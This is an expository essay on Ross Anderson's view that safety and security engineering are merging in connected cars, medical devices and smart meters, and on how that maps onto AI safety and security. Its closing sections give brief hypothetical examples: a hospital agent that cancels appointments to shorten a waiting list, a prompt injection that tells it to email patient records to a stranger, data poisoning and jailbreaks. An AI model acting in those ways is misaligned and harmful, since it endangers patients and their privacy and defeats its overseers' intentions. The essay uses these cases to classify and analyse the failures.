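# Ross Anderson on the merging of safety and security engineering, and the comparison with AI safety and AI security

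## Why connected devices join safety and security

Safety engineering means designing systems so that faults, mistakes and chance events do not cause harm. Security engineering means designing systems to stay dependable when someone tries to make them fail. The two fields developed separately, with different standards, test laboratories and professional habits. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who died in March 2024, argued that this separation stops making sense once cars, pacemakers and electricity meters go online. The third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) sets out the argument at length. People who work on artificial intelligence now also talk about safety and security, and they face a similar question about whether the two are separate jobs.

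The argument took shape in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which wanted to know what would happen to safety regulation when computers sat invisibly inside everything. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy*, examined road vehicles, medical devices and electricity supply. They submitted the work in September 2016 and the Commission released it a year later. In a shorter academic version, Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, told industry that safety and security were merging, and that engineers on each side would have to learn the other side's trade. (The "Internet of Things" is the usual name for everyday devices with a network connection.)

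### Two ways to draw the line

Safety is usually defined as protection against accidents, and security as protection against malice. The computer scientist Hankin (2017), in *The interaction between safety and security*, thought these definitions based on cause left something out. He offered a second pair based on the direction of harm, in which safety protects the surroundings from the system and security protects the system from its surroundings.

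The two pairs of definitions usually agree, but not always. A flood that ruins a control room is a safety matter by cause but a security matter by direction. An attack that disables a car's brakes through its network is a security matter by cause, but it is both by direction, because the harm passes into the car and then out to people in the road. Connected devices produce many such cases, which is one reason the old labels have started to fit poorly.

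Many European languages use a single word for both safety and security. Leverett and colleagues list the German *Sicherheit*, the French *sûreté*, the Spanish *seguridad*, the Italian *sicurezza* and the Swedish *trygghet*. The shared word hints at a connection but proves little, because it has not produced a shared profession. The same study found that European laboratories tend to test for either safety or security. Anderson distinguished the two by cause. In the textbook chapter *Secure Systems Development*, he wrote that the main difference between the fields is what each assumes about failure. Safety engineers assume that components fail at random, while security engineers assume that an opponent chooses which component fails, when and how.

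### How connection changes the problem

Anderson observed on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that engineers had learned to build two kinds of fairly secure system. Phones and laptops run complex software that is exposed to attackers, and they stay fairly secure because their vendors keep patching them. Safety-critical machinery ran simple, stable software that its makers tested thoroughly and kept off the internet. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), another chapter of the textbook, he added that patching a car or a medical device used to mean recalling it, so manufacturers tested hard before sale and then hoped for the best.

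Flaws in a laptop were tolerable because repairs came quickly, while a car could do without quick repairs because hardly anyone could reach its software from outside. Connecting the car to the internet removes that protection, and the flaws that testing missed are still there.

Anderson drew on reliability theory to estimate how many flaws testing misses. In large and complex systems, the chance that the *t*-th test fails tends to shrink only as *k/t*, where *k* is a constant, so the average time between failures grows in proportion to the time spent testing. An engineer who wants a million hours between failures needs about a million hours of tests. That is expensive, but it can be feasible when failures happen only by chance and no attacker is trying to cause them.

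The same statistics look much worse against a human opponent. *Assurance and Sustainability* gives a simplified example in which a product has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who can manage 10,000 hours of testing a year finds about ten of them. A defender with 100 million hours finds about 100,000, a tenth of the total. The chance that the defender has already found any particular one of the attacker's bugs is therefore only 10%. The attacker needs only one bug that the defender has missed, and the chance that the defender has found all ten is one in ten billion. Anderson qualified the example because real bugs are not independent, and a vendor who finds a way to block a whole class of them may remove thousands at once. The example overstates the attacker's advantage wherever vendors can do that, though new classes keep turning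 up.

An opponent can turn a rare event into a common one. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows how, although its case involved no malice. Its faults injured six patients between 1985 and 1987, and three of them died. The dangerous behaviour depended on the precise timing of the operator's inputs, and for some time nobody could reproduce it. Leverett and colleagues recount that a physicist at one of the hospitals then experimented until he could trigger it deliberately. After that, anyone who knew his procedure could do the same. If machines are connected to a network, an attacker with such a procedure can use it remotely and on many of them.

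Safety testers look for failures under typical operation and loading, and they value tests that give the same result every time. Security testers look for combinations of input and circumstance that nobody anticipated. Safety and security engineers can still share the underlying analysis. *Secure Systems Development* gives an example from a draft standard on vehicle cybersecurity. A driver who loses the headlamps at night may crash, so the safety engineer fits at least two lamps and traces how the switch might fail. The security engineer adds to the same analysis an attacker who has taken over the car's entertainment system and uses it to send a false "lamp off" message at speed. The hazard is the same, but the remedy may now include a barrier between the cabin's network and the one that controls the drivetrain.

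### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer has sold a million identical vehicles, and one odd combination of inputs disables their brakes. In ordinary driving, each vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering that combination in a given year, independently of the others.

The expected number of failures in a year is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, which is one. The probability of at least one failure is

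1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. The probability of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. A regulator could look at those figures and reasonably decide to live with them.

Now suppose that someone discovers the combination and can send it to every vehicle over the mobile network. As many as a million sets of brakes can fail on the same afternoon. The bug has not changed, but the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies, because it measured how often ordinary driving happens to produce the combination, and an attacker can produce it deliberately.

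The assumption of independence fails, but the average of one failure a year did not depend on it. If each vehicle's chance of failure stays at one in a million but all the vehicles fail together or not at all, the average is still one. It now comes from 999,999 years with no failures and one year with a million. The 63% and the tiny chance of ten failures did depend on independence, so both are now wrong. When an attacker causes the failures, there is also no reason to think that the bad year has a probability of one in a million. If the probability is one in a hundred, the expected number of failures is 10,000 a year. Nobody can tell from accident records which of those two probabilities is nearer the truth.

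Backup equipment is the traditional protection against rare failures, but it works less well against software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Suppose every vehicle had a second brake controller. If the two controllers failed independently, each with a chance of one in a million, both would fail together with a chance of one in a trillion, and the whole fleet could expect one double failure in a million years. But if both run the same software, a message that defeats one also defeats the other. The second controller still protects the driver against a cracked circuit board, but not against a bug that both controllers share. *Secure Systems Development* notes that aviation standards generally require diversity as well as redundancy, so that one cause does not disable every copy. Running different software on the second controller would help, because an attacker would have to find a second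 flaw. But the chance of a double failure would not return to one in a trillion, because an attacker who has found both flaws can use them together.

A million is the upper limit, because some vehicles would be parked, out of coverage, or running another version of the software. Anderson made the same point with a flight-control system that an engineer has certified to fail once in a billion hours. The security engineer has to ask whether somebody can arrange the conditions for that failure and crash the aircraft on demand. Anderson called this programming Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's.

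### Cars, meters and pumps

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Anderson recounts in *Assurance and Sustainability* that they also hacked the car's parking-assistance feature to drive it off the road. The feature allowed anyone who could reach the right part of the network to control the steering. The recall was so large because many vehicles shared the weakness, which is the correlation in the worked example. It covered vehicles whether or not anyone had attacked them, and a demonstration on one car does not establish that an attacker could have crashed a million.

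Electricity supply shows the effect of scale more plainly. If every home has a smart meter with a remotely operated off switch, a single command that reached every meter might black out the country, which no ordinary meter fault would do. In 2010 Anderson and a colleague asked whether Britain should install such meters without first making sure that an enemy could not use the switch. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, then became involved in redesigning the meters' security.

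American power companies provide an example of the opposite mistake, a security measure that damaged reliability. Their regulator required cybersecurity controls at any generating plant that could start up while the grid was down, and did not let operators pass the cost on to customers. Some plant managers responded by removing the auxiliary diesel generators that gave their plants this ability. Leverett and colleagues concluded that the rule left the grid less secure, including against random failure. This supports Anderson's case because it shows that security rules for a power station also affect its safety, even when the people setting them don't realize it.

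Anderson returned most often to the case of infusion pumps, which feed drugs and fluids into a patient's veins. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told hospitals to stop using one model, the Hospira Symbiq, a year after a researcher had shown that an outsider could reach it over wifi and alter the dose. No patient had died from such an attack, but patients were dying because nurses misread or mispressed the controls of ordinary pumps. A hospital may own pumps from six vendors, each with a different layout. Even two pumps sold as the same model, the BodyGuard 545, had different controls, and nurses raised the dose by pressing 2 on one and 5 on the other. Despite a series of complaints, the FDA appeared never to have recalled a pump for such faults.

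*Assurance and Sustainability* puts American deaths from infusion pumps in the low tens of thousands a year in one passage and at several thousand in another. The 2017 study also gives a figure in the low tens of thousands, but for usability failures in all medical devices in the European Union. All these figures are far above zero, so the contrast still holds. The accounts also differ on a more important point. In the 2020 chapter, Anderson contrasted the Hospira warning with more than 300 other models that had only the usability problems. In 2017, Leverett and colleagues had written that at least 300 other devices had issues similar to Hospira's, and that the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many were vulnerable. If the 2017 description is right, the agency was slow to act on security too, and did so only where a researcher had staged a public demonstration.

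The case shows that the FDA acted quickly on a hazard that an attacker might exploit, but left alone one that was steadily killing people. The reason was partly institutional: the FDA reviewed paperwork and did not test pumps, and usability fell outside its scope, which Anderson had heard was the result of industry lobbying. The reason may also be partly psychological. In *Secure Systems Development*, Anderson remarked that people may dismiss a one-in-10,000 risk from bad design but be frightened by a one-in-10,000,000 risk when hackers are involved.

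The case shows much less about the size of either risk. A record of no deaths from hacked pumps is weak evidence of safety, because it may mean only that nobody had tried, and it is no evidence that hacking was the greater danger. Anderson suggested that the public may intuitively grasp that a low chance of failure gives little comfort when an attacker can choose the inputs. The pump case fits that explanation, which would make the FDA's warning sensible, but it also fits a plain dread of malice, which would make the warning an overreaction.

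### How far the two should merge

Some engineers would go further than Anderson. *Systems thinking for safety and security*, a December 2013 paper by Young and Leveson, starts from the losses that both professions try to prevent. They argue that a loss occurs when a system enters a vulnerable state and a threat exploits it. Analysts using the associated method, system-theoretic process analysis, first list the hazardous states and then design controls that keep the system out of them, whatever the cause. For the imaginary cars, an analyst would ask why a vehicle at speed ever accepts an instruction that disables its brakes. A rule that rejects the instruction works against both a faulty sensor and a hacker. The method doesn't use probabilities, so it doesn't depend on failures being independent.

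That is a considerable strength, and Anderson accepted that such methods carry over to security. But the adversary still matters in two ways. First, the rule depends on the car's speed, and an attacker may be able to falsify the speed reading while sending the bad instruction, whereas a random fault is unlikely to do both at once. Second, no manufacturer can fix every hazard at once, and deciding which to fix first requires considering how likely each one is.

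The best reason for keeping the fields apart is that they estimate likelihood differently. Hankin pointed out that safety specialists often measure risk from actuarial tables, while security specialists more often start from threats to information. Accident statistics can predict roughly how many brake lines will corrode next year, but not whether a criminal gang will target brakes. Combining the two estimates gives a result that is part measurement and part guess, and the reader can't tell which part is which. Hankin himself thought that the two approaches must converge as computers take control of physical equipment. He also reported a second argument for some separation, which is that engineers can use an insecure component in a safe system if they confine its effects, for example with the barrier between a car's two networks. But somebody must still do the security work of checking that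 the barrier holds against an attacker.

Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues (2018), in *Security-Informed Safety*, took a position in between. They wrote codes of practice for the rail and car industries that add security to the existing safety process without replacing existing standards. The codes cover security problems that could endanger people, and leave out theft, privacy and confidentiality where these have no direct bearing on safety. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of the correlation problem, in which one shared vulnerability can create hazards across a whole class of systems. They also point out that safety industries learn by sharing accounts of accidents and near misses, while security teams withhold details of a flaw until they have fixed it. A full merger would have to reconcile these practices.

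The worked example supports little more than this narrower merger. If an attacker can cause physical harm through a device, its safety engineers cannot leave defending against attacks to another department. This does not make all security a branch of safety, because some security failures, such as the theft of a customer database, need not injure anyone.

In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson compared the safety and security professions to two galaxies slowly merging. He conceded that their members did not speak each other's languages, had incompatible standards and even disagreed about how to make standards. Leverett and colleagues had met many safety experts who dismissed security as not their job. IEC 61508, a basic safety standard for electrical and electronic equipment, focuses on keeping failure probabilities within bounds and does not cover malicious attacks. Power engineers,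 who are used to complying with every relevant standard, found that computer security has standards that contradict each other. For example, one well-known model lets information flow only upwards through a system's levels, while another lets it flow only downwards.

Until 2017, Cambridge taught undergraduates security in separate courses and covered safety mainly under software engineering. That year Anderson merged the two into a first-year course that treats them as the single task of designing systems to limit harm, whether or not an adversary causes it. Leverett and colleagues expected the same change to take decades among working engineers.

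## Certification, patching and what European law adopted

Before cars went online, their makers did most of the safety work ahead of the first sale. A carmaker built a few hundred prototypes, had some crash-tested, had inspectors check the software and obtained approval under more than 100 regulations, then raised production and sold millions of cars. Anderson (2018), in *Making Security Sustainable*, put this cycle of design, testing and approval at about five years. This work produced a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its stated use. Carmakers paid most of the cost of making that case before sales began.

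Safety problems found late were expensive. When a Swedish journalist found that swerving to avoid an elk could roll the new Mercedes A-Class, the company redesigned the suspension and the electronic stabilisation, and the delay to the launch cost it $200 million. But such problems were rare enough for the industry to organise itself around a single large approval.

### From one approval to monthly updates

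Anderson and his co-authors expected connected cars to follow the software industry's cycle for reporting and patching flaws. Someone outside the company finds a flaw and reports it to the maker, directly or through a neutral body such as a computer emergency response team. The finder keeps it secret for a fixed period while the maker writes a patch, tests it and ships it with a regular update. Then the finder publishes the details.

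The deadline matters because a vendor can ignore a private report without one, while immediate publication leaves every user exposed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, publishes after 90 days. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, this gets more than 97% of the flaws fixed. Carmakers were slow to accept the practice. In 2013 Volkswagen sued two universities to delay a paper on a weakness that thieves were already exploiting in its remote key system.

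Patching a car takes extra steps because it has dozens of processors from many suppliers. The carmaker has to get the right supplier to change its part, check the change against all the other parts and revise the safety case before releasing the patch. *Making Security Sustainable* describes the result as monthly upgrades with a safety case maintained in real time.

Patching could also prevent ordinary accidents. Leverett and colleagues called it an optimised form of product recall. They argued that a regulator can justify ordering a recall that costs billions only for a very serious hazard, but that if a fix costs a few million to investigate, write, test and ship, the regulator should also order fixes for hazards that do only millions in damage.

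Test laboratories would have to change their methods as well as their timetable. Security testers often use fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system large numbers of inputs to see whether any of them produces an unsafe result. A run that finds no unsafe result is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Leverett and colleagues added that a tester may be unable to repeat a successful attack months later, because the maker has patched the software or someone has changed the configuration. Accident investigators therefore need to reproduce a fault promptly or keep detailed logs. Monthly updates also mean that a test report, which under the old cycle described the car customers were driving, may describe software that nobody runs any more.

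### What a patch does to a certificate

A commenter on Anderson's Light Blue Touchpaper post about the study stated the central difficulty. A certifier has to show that a system does what is needed and that it does nothing else. An unpatched flaw undermines the second claim, because an attacker can make the system do something its designers had ruled out. A patch removes the flaw but changes the system, so the certifier has to show again that it does what is needed.

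Suppose a regulator has approved version 1 of a brake controller after long tests, and a researcher then finds a message that disables the brakes. The maker writes version 2, which rejects the message. Version 2 probably still stops the car in the required distance, but all the evidence for that comes from version 1. The new check might delay or reject a genuine braking command. The maker can ship version 2 after brief tests and accept that risk, or repeat the whole approval while the cars on the road still have a flaw that more and more people know about.

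The second claim is also much harder to test than the first. An engineer can measure stopping distance, but no finite set of tests can show that a complicated program does nothing beyond what it is meant to do. People will therefore keep finding flaws, and manufacturers will keep issuing patches. Monthly updates would produce 60 versions in one of the old five-year approval cycles, and 180 over a car's 15-year life.

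A patch invalidates more of the earlier test evidence when it can affect more of the system. Anderson noted that in a system built from well-tested components, most failures come from the new code. A small patch leaves some of the earlier testing valid, but the evidence is weakest for the code the maker just changed. A bad patch also reaches the whole fleet at about the same time, so a million cars can fail together without an attack.

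In 2017 the FDA recalled 465,000 St Jude pacemakers for a software update, after a report that someone could hack them. The report was controversial because an investment firm that promoted it had bet against the company's shares. Patients had to go to hospital for the update because it carried a small risk of making the device fail. Doctors had to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack, which nobody could estimate from accident records.

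In *Future challenges in security engineering*, Anderson (2022) called the problem a trilemma between safety, security and sustainability. A maker that never patches a product can keep it certified and cheap to support, until it goes online and somebody hacks it. Patching breaks the certification, and recertifying with current methods can make the cost of keeping a safety rating "sky high".

The phrase "with current methods" implies that other methods could ease the conflict. If engineers can show that a patch affects only one part of the car, they can retest that part and its connections and keep the rest of the evidence. Leverett and colleagues wanted stable interfaces between subsystems that engineers could verify as safe and secure, which would make this easier. Large software companies already run billions of automated test cases overnight on each new version. These methods won't cover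 every case, since some patches change how the whole car behaves and some tests need a real car on a real road. But they suggest that the conflict is mostly about cost and delay, and that a maker can reduce both by designing for patches early.

### Paying for decades of support

Carmakers test software on a "lab car", a rig that holds all of a vehicle's processors and equipment to simulate driving. Leverett and colleagues put the price of a rig at $50,000 or more, and noted that carmakers would rather rebuild rigs for new models than keep hundreds of old ones. Three hundred rigs at the lowest price would cost $15 million, far less than a recall costing billions, so the rigs alone don't look like the main obstacle.

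Maintaining old software may be harder. The tools that built it often won't run on a modern computer. Newer compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, sometimes delete steps that a programmer added for security, because those steps don't affect the output. Some suppliers will neither promise long-term maintenance nor hand over their source code, which leaves components that nobody can maintain.

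Phone makers avoid much of this by making models obsolete quickly. Google patched its Nexus phones for three years, but the average British car was 14.8 years old when it was scrapped, as of Anderson's 2022 talk. He suggested that buyers might reasonably expect about 20 years of updates for a car model: three during development, seven while it is on sale and ten after the last one leaves the showroom. He suggested perhaps 40 years for an electricity substation. Carmakers had a shorter period in mind, and some wanted owners to scrap a car after six years and buy another.

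Anderson objected to scrapping cars early because making their replacements emits carbon. He estimated that making a car emits about as much carbon as burning the fuel it uses in its lifetime. On Light Blue Touchpaper he wrote that cutting cars' average life from 200,000 miles to 70,000 would treble the industry's emissions. This figure is roughly right for manufacturing alone, because the same amount of driving would need 2.9 times as many cars.

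With fuel included, the increase is smaller. If manufacture emits one unit and fuel emits another over 200,000 miles, a long-lived car emits 1.0 unit per 100,000 miles. A short-lived car emits 1 + 0.35 = 1.35 units over 70,000 miles, or about 1.93 per 100,000, so total emissions per mile would nearly double. This result depends heavily on the estimate that manufacture emits as much as a lifetime's fuel, which is high for a petrol car. If manufacture emitted only a quarter as much as the fuel, the increase would be about 37%. That is still a good reason to keep cars on the road, though a weaker one than Anderson gave.

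Somebody has to pay for the support. One suggestion was to make carmakers publish their source code after ten years, but volunteers would still have no lab car to test on. Leverett and colleagues thought regulators would have to compel manufacturers to keep patching for decades. They thought parts makers might also contribute, because companies that sell expensive parts have a reason to keep the software around them working. A wing mirror with a camera, for example, costs about $1,000 to replace, compared with $100 for an ordinary motorised one.

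### How manufacturers and operators get round the rules

Long support also gives manufacturers lasting control over products they have sold. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had installed software in its cars to cheat on emissions tests. The chief executives of Volkswagen and Audi lost their jobs, and the companies paid billions in settlements. Testers assume that a car behaves on the road as it does in the laboratory, and Volkswagen had deliberately made that assumption false. Anderson concluded in *Assurance and Sustainability* that the threat model, the engineer's account of who might attack a system and how, now had to include the vendor.

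Volkswagen was deceiving the regulator, not trying to hurt its drivers. Monthly updates would give a dishonest maker many more chances to deceive regulators. They also create temptations for an honest maker. Leverett and colleagues had seen a consumer electronics company push a compulsory update that repaired its copy protection but left open a security hole that attackers were using. They imagined a carmaker that would fix faulty brakes only if the owner accepted radio advertisements at red lights.

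Some American power plants removed their auxiliary generators to escape a security rule, which was a different kind of failure because they didn't need to cheat. The regulator could fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaches. Some transmission operators removed internet connections to avoid the same rule, but left dial-up and Bluetooth links open to attack. The account is based on a 2008 conference and on informants, and doesn't include the number of plants that removed their generators. It is good evidence that the rule created a bad incentive, though only weak evidence of how much damage followed.

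Leverett and colleagues saw a similar incentive in Europe's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which covered products but not services. If faulty navigation caused an accident, the maker of a navigation device would be liable, but the provider of an online map might not be. Companies could therefore escape liability by moving safety-critical functions to a server.

### The recommendations and the law

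The study made seven recommendations to the European Commission and also argued that vehicle approval should extend to software updates. The table pairs the main proposals with the closest rules that followed.

| Proposal | Closest later rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency with safety and security engineers | Cybersecurity Act (2019) | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a wider role |
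| Connected products that can receive patches | Sale of Goods Directive (2019) and Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | The directive applies; most of the Act waits until December 2027 |
| Reports of flaws to users and regulators | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 |
| Liability for software and services | Product Liability Directive (2024) | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
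| Software updates within vehicle approval | UN Regulations 155 and 156 (2020) | Apply to new cars in the EU since July 2024 |

European law closely resembles the study's recommendations in places, but it is much harder to show that the study caused any of this. The agency is the clearest example. The study's recommendation allowed for either a new body or a larger existing one, and in their academic paper Leverett and colleagues argued for a new one because ENISA was based in Crete, had too few engineers and concentrated on national security, and because they expected intelligence agencies to block any reform.

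The Cybersecurity Act then expanded ENISA anyway, making it the main source of cybersecurity advice for other European bodies. By Anderson's account, this was mainly because of Brexit rather than the study. British and French intelligence agencies had lobbied to keep ENISA far from Brussels, and Britain's vote to leave changed the politics. But ENISA remained a cybersecurity agency, without the experts in safety and usability that the study had recommended.

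Two of the study's three authors had already proposed in 2008 that vendors should certify their own products as secure by default. In 2020 ETSI, a standards body with about 800 member organisations, issued EN 303 645, a security standard for connected consumer devices. Anderson thought it would partly achieve what the study wanted. But he pointed out that, because it was only a standard, a customs officer in Rotterdam could not use it to send a container of toys back to China.

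The Sale of Goods Directive gave buyers of goods with digital elements a legal right to necessary updates for two years, by Anderson's reading, or for longer where a customer could reasonably expect it. The directive does not specify how long a customer can reasonably expect updates for a fridge or a car, and it puts the duty on the seller, who may not control the software.

In October 2016 Anderson presented the study in Brussels to about 100 policy and security people, who he reported were receptive. On the train home he learned that the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had knocked out Twitter. Many of the devices were cameras that nobody could patch. Consumer groups, green parties and right-to-repair campaigners were already complaining about products that stopped working when their software support ended. Industry lobbyists defeated the first attempts at a law. The study was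 one of several pressures, and Anderson's account doesn't show how much of the effect was due to it.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by putting duties on manufacturers. From December 2027, when the Act applies in full (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*), they must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally of at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must also supply security updates separately from new features, which reasonably addresses the hypothetical case of the carmaker with the advertisements. Five years is much less than the 15 that Anderson suggested for household appliances.

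The reporting duties came first. Under ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to national incident response teams and to ENISA. The Act also requires makers to tell affected users, as the study had recommended. But the study also recommended that safety regulators receive this information, so that security agencies could not hoard it, and the new system still runs mainly through cybersecurity bodies.

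The Act also leaves out cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Of the three industries in the study, only electricity metering falls largely within it. The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires makers to consider information security when they develop software. The study is less likely to have led to this requirement, because the revision was already under way when the study was written.

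Anderson reported in 2020 that the Commission had found it too hard to extend liability to services. Four years later, the new Product Liability Directive defined software as a product, however a company supplies it. It also treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. This closes most of the gap in liability between the navigation device and the online map. A manufacturer can now be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control. The directive still excludes damage to property used only for business, a limit that the study had criticised. The authors predicted the problem well, but it is difficult to credit them with the solution, given the Commission's earlier reluctance.

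The vehicle rules came through a United Nations body that also includes Japan and South Korea. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks both before and after sale. Regulation 156 covers software updates and directly addresses the conflict between patching and certification. Carmakers must assess and record whether each update affects any system that regulators have approved. If it does, they may have to go back to the approval authority; otherwise they can ship the patch. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach for other products, since a security patch that leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not normally require a new assessment.

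This is a sensible compromise, because it lets most patches go out quickly and saves the slow procedure for changes that need it. Authorities also inspect the carmaker's update process, and the carmaker must renew its certificate for that process every three years. But the manufacturer is the first to judge each patch, and Volkswagen had given regulators a reason to distrust manufacturers only a few years earlier.

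## How AI safety and AI security are defined and divided

Carmakers and power companies had working definitions of safety and security before networks mixed the two, but people who work on AI have never agreed on theirs. Loosely, AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing harm, and AI security means protecting them from attackers. But in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found researchers who place attacks on models inside AI safety, and a definition from the security world that makes AI safety a part of AI security. Much of the confusion is about whether deliberate misuse belongs under safety or security.

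### Cause, direction and what is protected

Early technical work on AI safety concentrated on accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour by a machine learning system, for example because its designers gave it the wrong objective. The paper supported work on security but treated it as a separate concern. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) still distinguishes the two by cause, as Anderson did for cars, and classes intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations as security problems.

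Qi and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by the direction of harm, much as Hankin did: safety protects the system's surroundings, and security protects the system itself, mainly from malicious outsiders. They apply this distinction to a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests). Critics had pointed out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making instructions were too naive to be useful in practice. That is a reasonable point about safety, because little harm reaches the outside world. But bypassing the guardrail is still a security failure, and the same failure could do far more damage in a more capable model.

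The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) divides the fields by what they protect. AI safety protects people and society from harms caused by AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security protects AI systems from attacks that might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. This means protecting the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

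The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, also uses "safety" in a wide sense that covers both attacks and accidents. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the newest edition (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Cyberattacks come under malicious use, and a possible loss of control comes under malfunctions.

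### Six failures in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that reads referral letters, books appointments and helps staff with scans. The agent makes an honest error when it tries to do what the staff want and fails, for instance by misreading a blurred scan. It takes a misaligned action when it competently pursues something nobody wanted, for instance by cancelling appointments when told to shorten the waiting list. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), on agents that operate computers, separates the two partly by the agent's reasoning, where that is available. The behaviour is more than a mistake if the reasoning shows a coordinated effort towards a harmful outcome even though nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions or surroundings.

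A user can misuse an agent even if the agent has no fault. A clerk, for example, might have it write letters that trick patients into revealing their bank details. In prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as an instruction in a referral letter to email patient records to a stranger. An attacker can also poison the training data by altering the examples that the model learns from, perhaps so that it later misses a particular disease. An intruder who steals a copy of the model's weights from the developer's servers can run the model without its guardrails.

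The table applies the three definitions to these examples. Some entries are a matter of judgement.

| Failure | By cause | By direction of harm | By what is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Misaligned action | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Misuse by a user | Security | Safety, or both if the user breaks a guardrail | Safety |
| Prompt injection | Security | Both | Both |
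| Poisoned training data | Security | Both | Both |
| Stolen weights | Security | Security | Security |

Misuse is the only failure that switches completely between safety and security depending on the definition. Judged by cause, it is a security matter because the clerk means harm. But the clerk has not attacked the agent, which works as usual while the patients lose their money. If the clerk had to use a jailbreak, Qi and colleagues would count the broken guardrail as a security failure as well. It is less clear whether the British definition of security would cover the jailbreak, since nobody has stolen or damaged the agent.

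Prompt injection and poisoned data move from security alone to both safety and security, like the remote attack on a car's brakes, because the harm passes through the system to people outside it. Qi and colleagues considered their definition compatible with the British one, and the two agree on nearly every row. Stealing model weights counts as a security problem throughout, but if the thief then uses the model for fraud, the fraud counts as misuse.

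The misaligned action still counts as a safety problem, though it fits awkwardly there when safety and security are divided by cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a fuller version of the 2016 definition, in which an accident happens when the designer had one task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. By that definition the cancelled appointments are an accident, even if the agent cancelled them on purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts misalignment in a separate category, on the grounds that the system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Dividing harm into accidents and human attacks leaves no obvious place for harm that the system pursued but no person intended. The other two definitions avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the agent intended.

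Human intentions can be unclear too. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed hostile inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

### New names and new remits

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 with both safety and security in its scope. Its founding paper listed four areas for early testing: capabilities that could help criminals and other attackers, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively constrain a system. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.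 Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later Kyle told Parliament, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that the department dealt with bias elsewhere. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had put bias and discrimination among the first things to test. The remit therefore shrank on bias. Other work on social effects continued, and the AI Security Institute features research on AI persuasion on its website, where it still gives its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

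Loss of control also stayed in the institute's remit. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A month earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had announced that ministers would consider covering loss of control through a cyber security bill. Britain thus has a security institute studying misaligned actions and may cover them in a security law, although they are safety failures under all three definitions in the table.

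The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The list also includes assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, but it does not mention loss of control.

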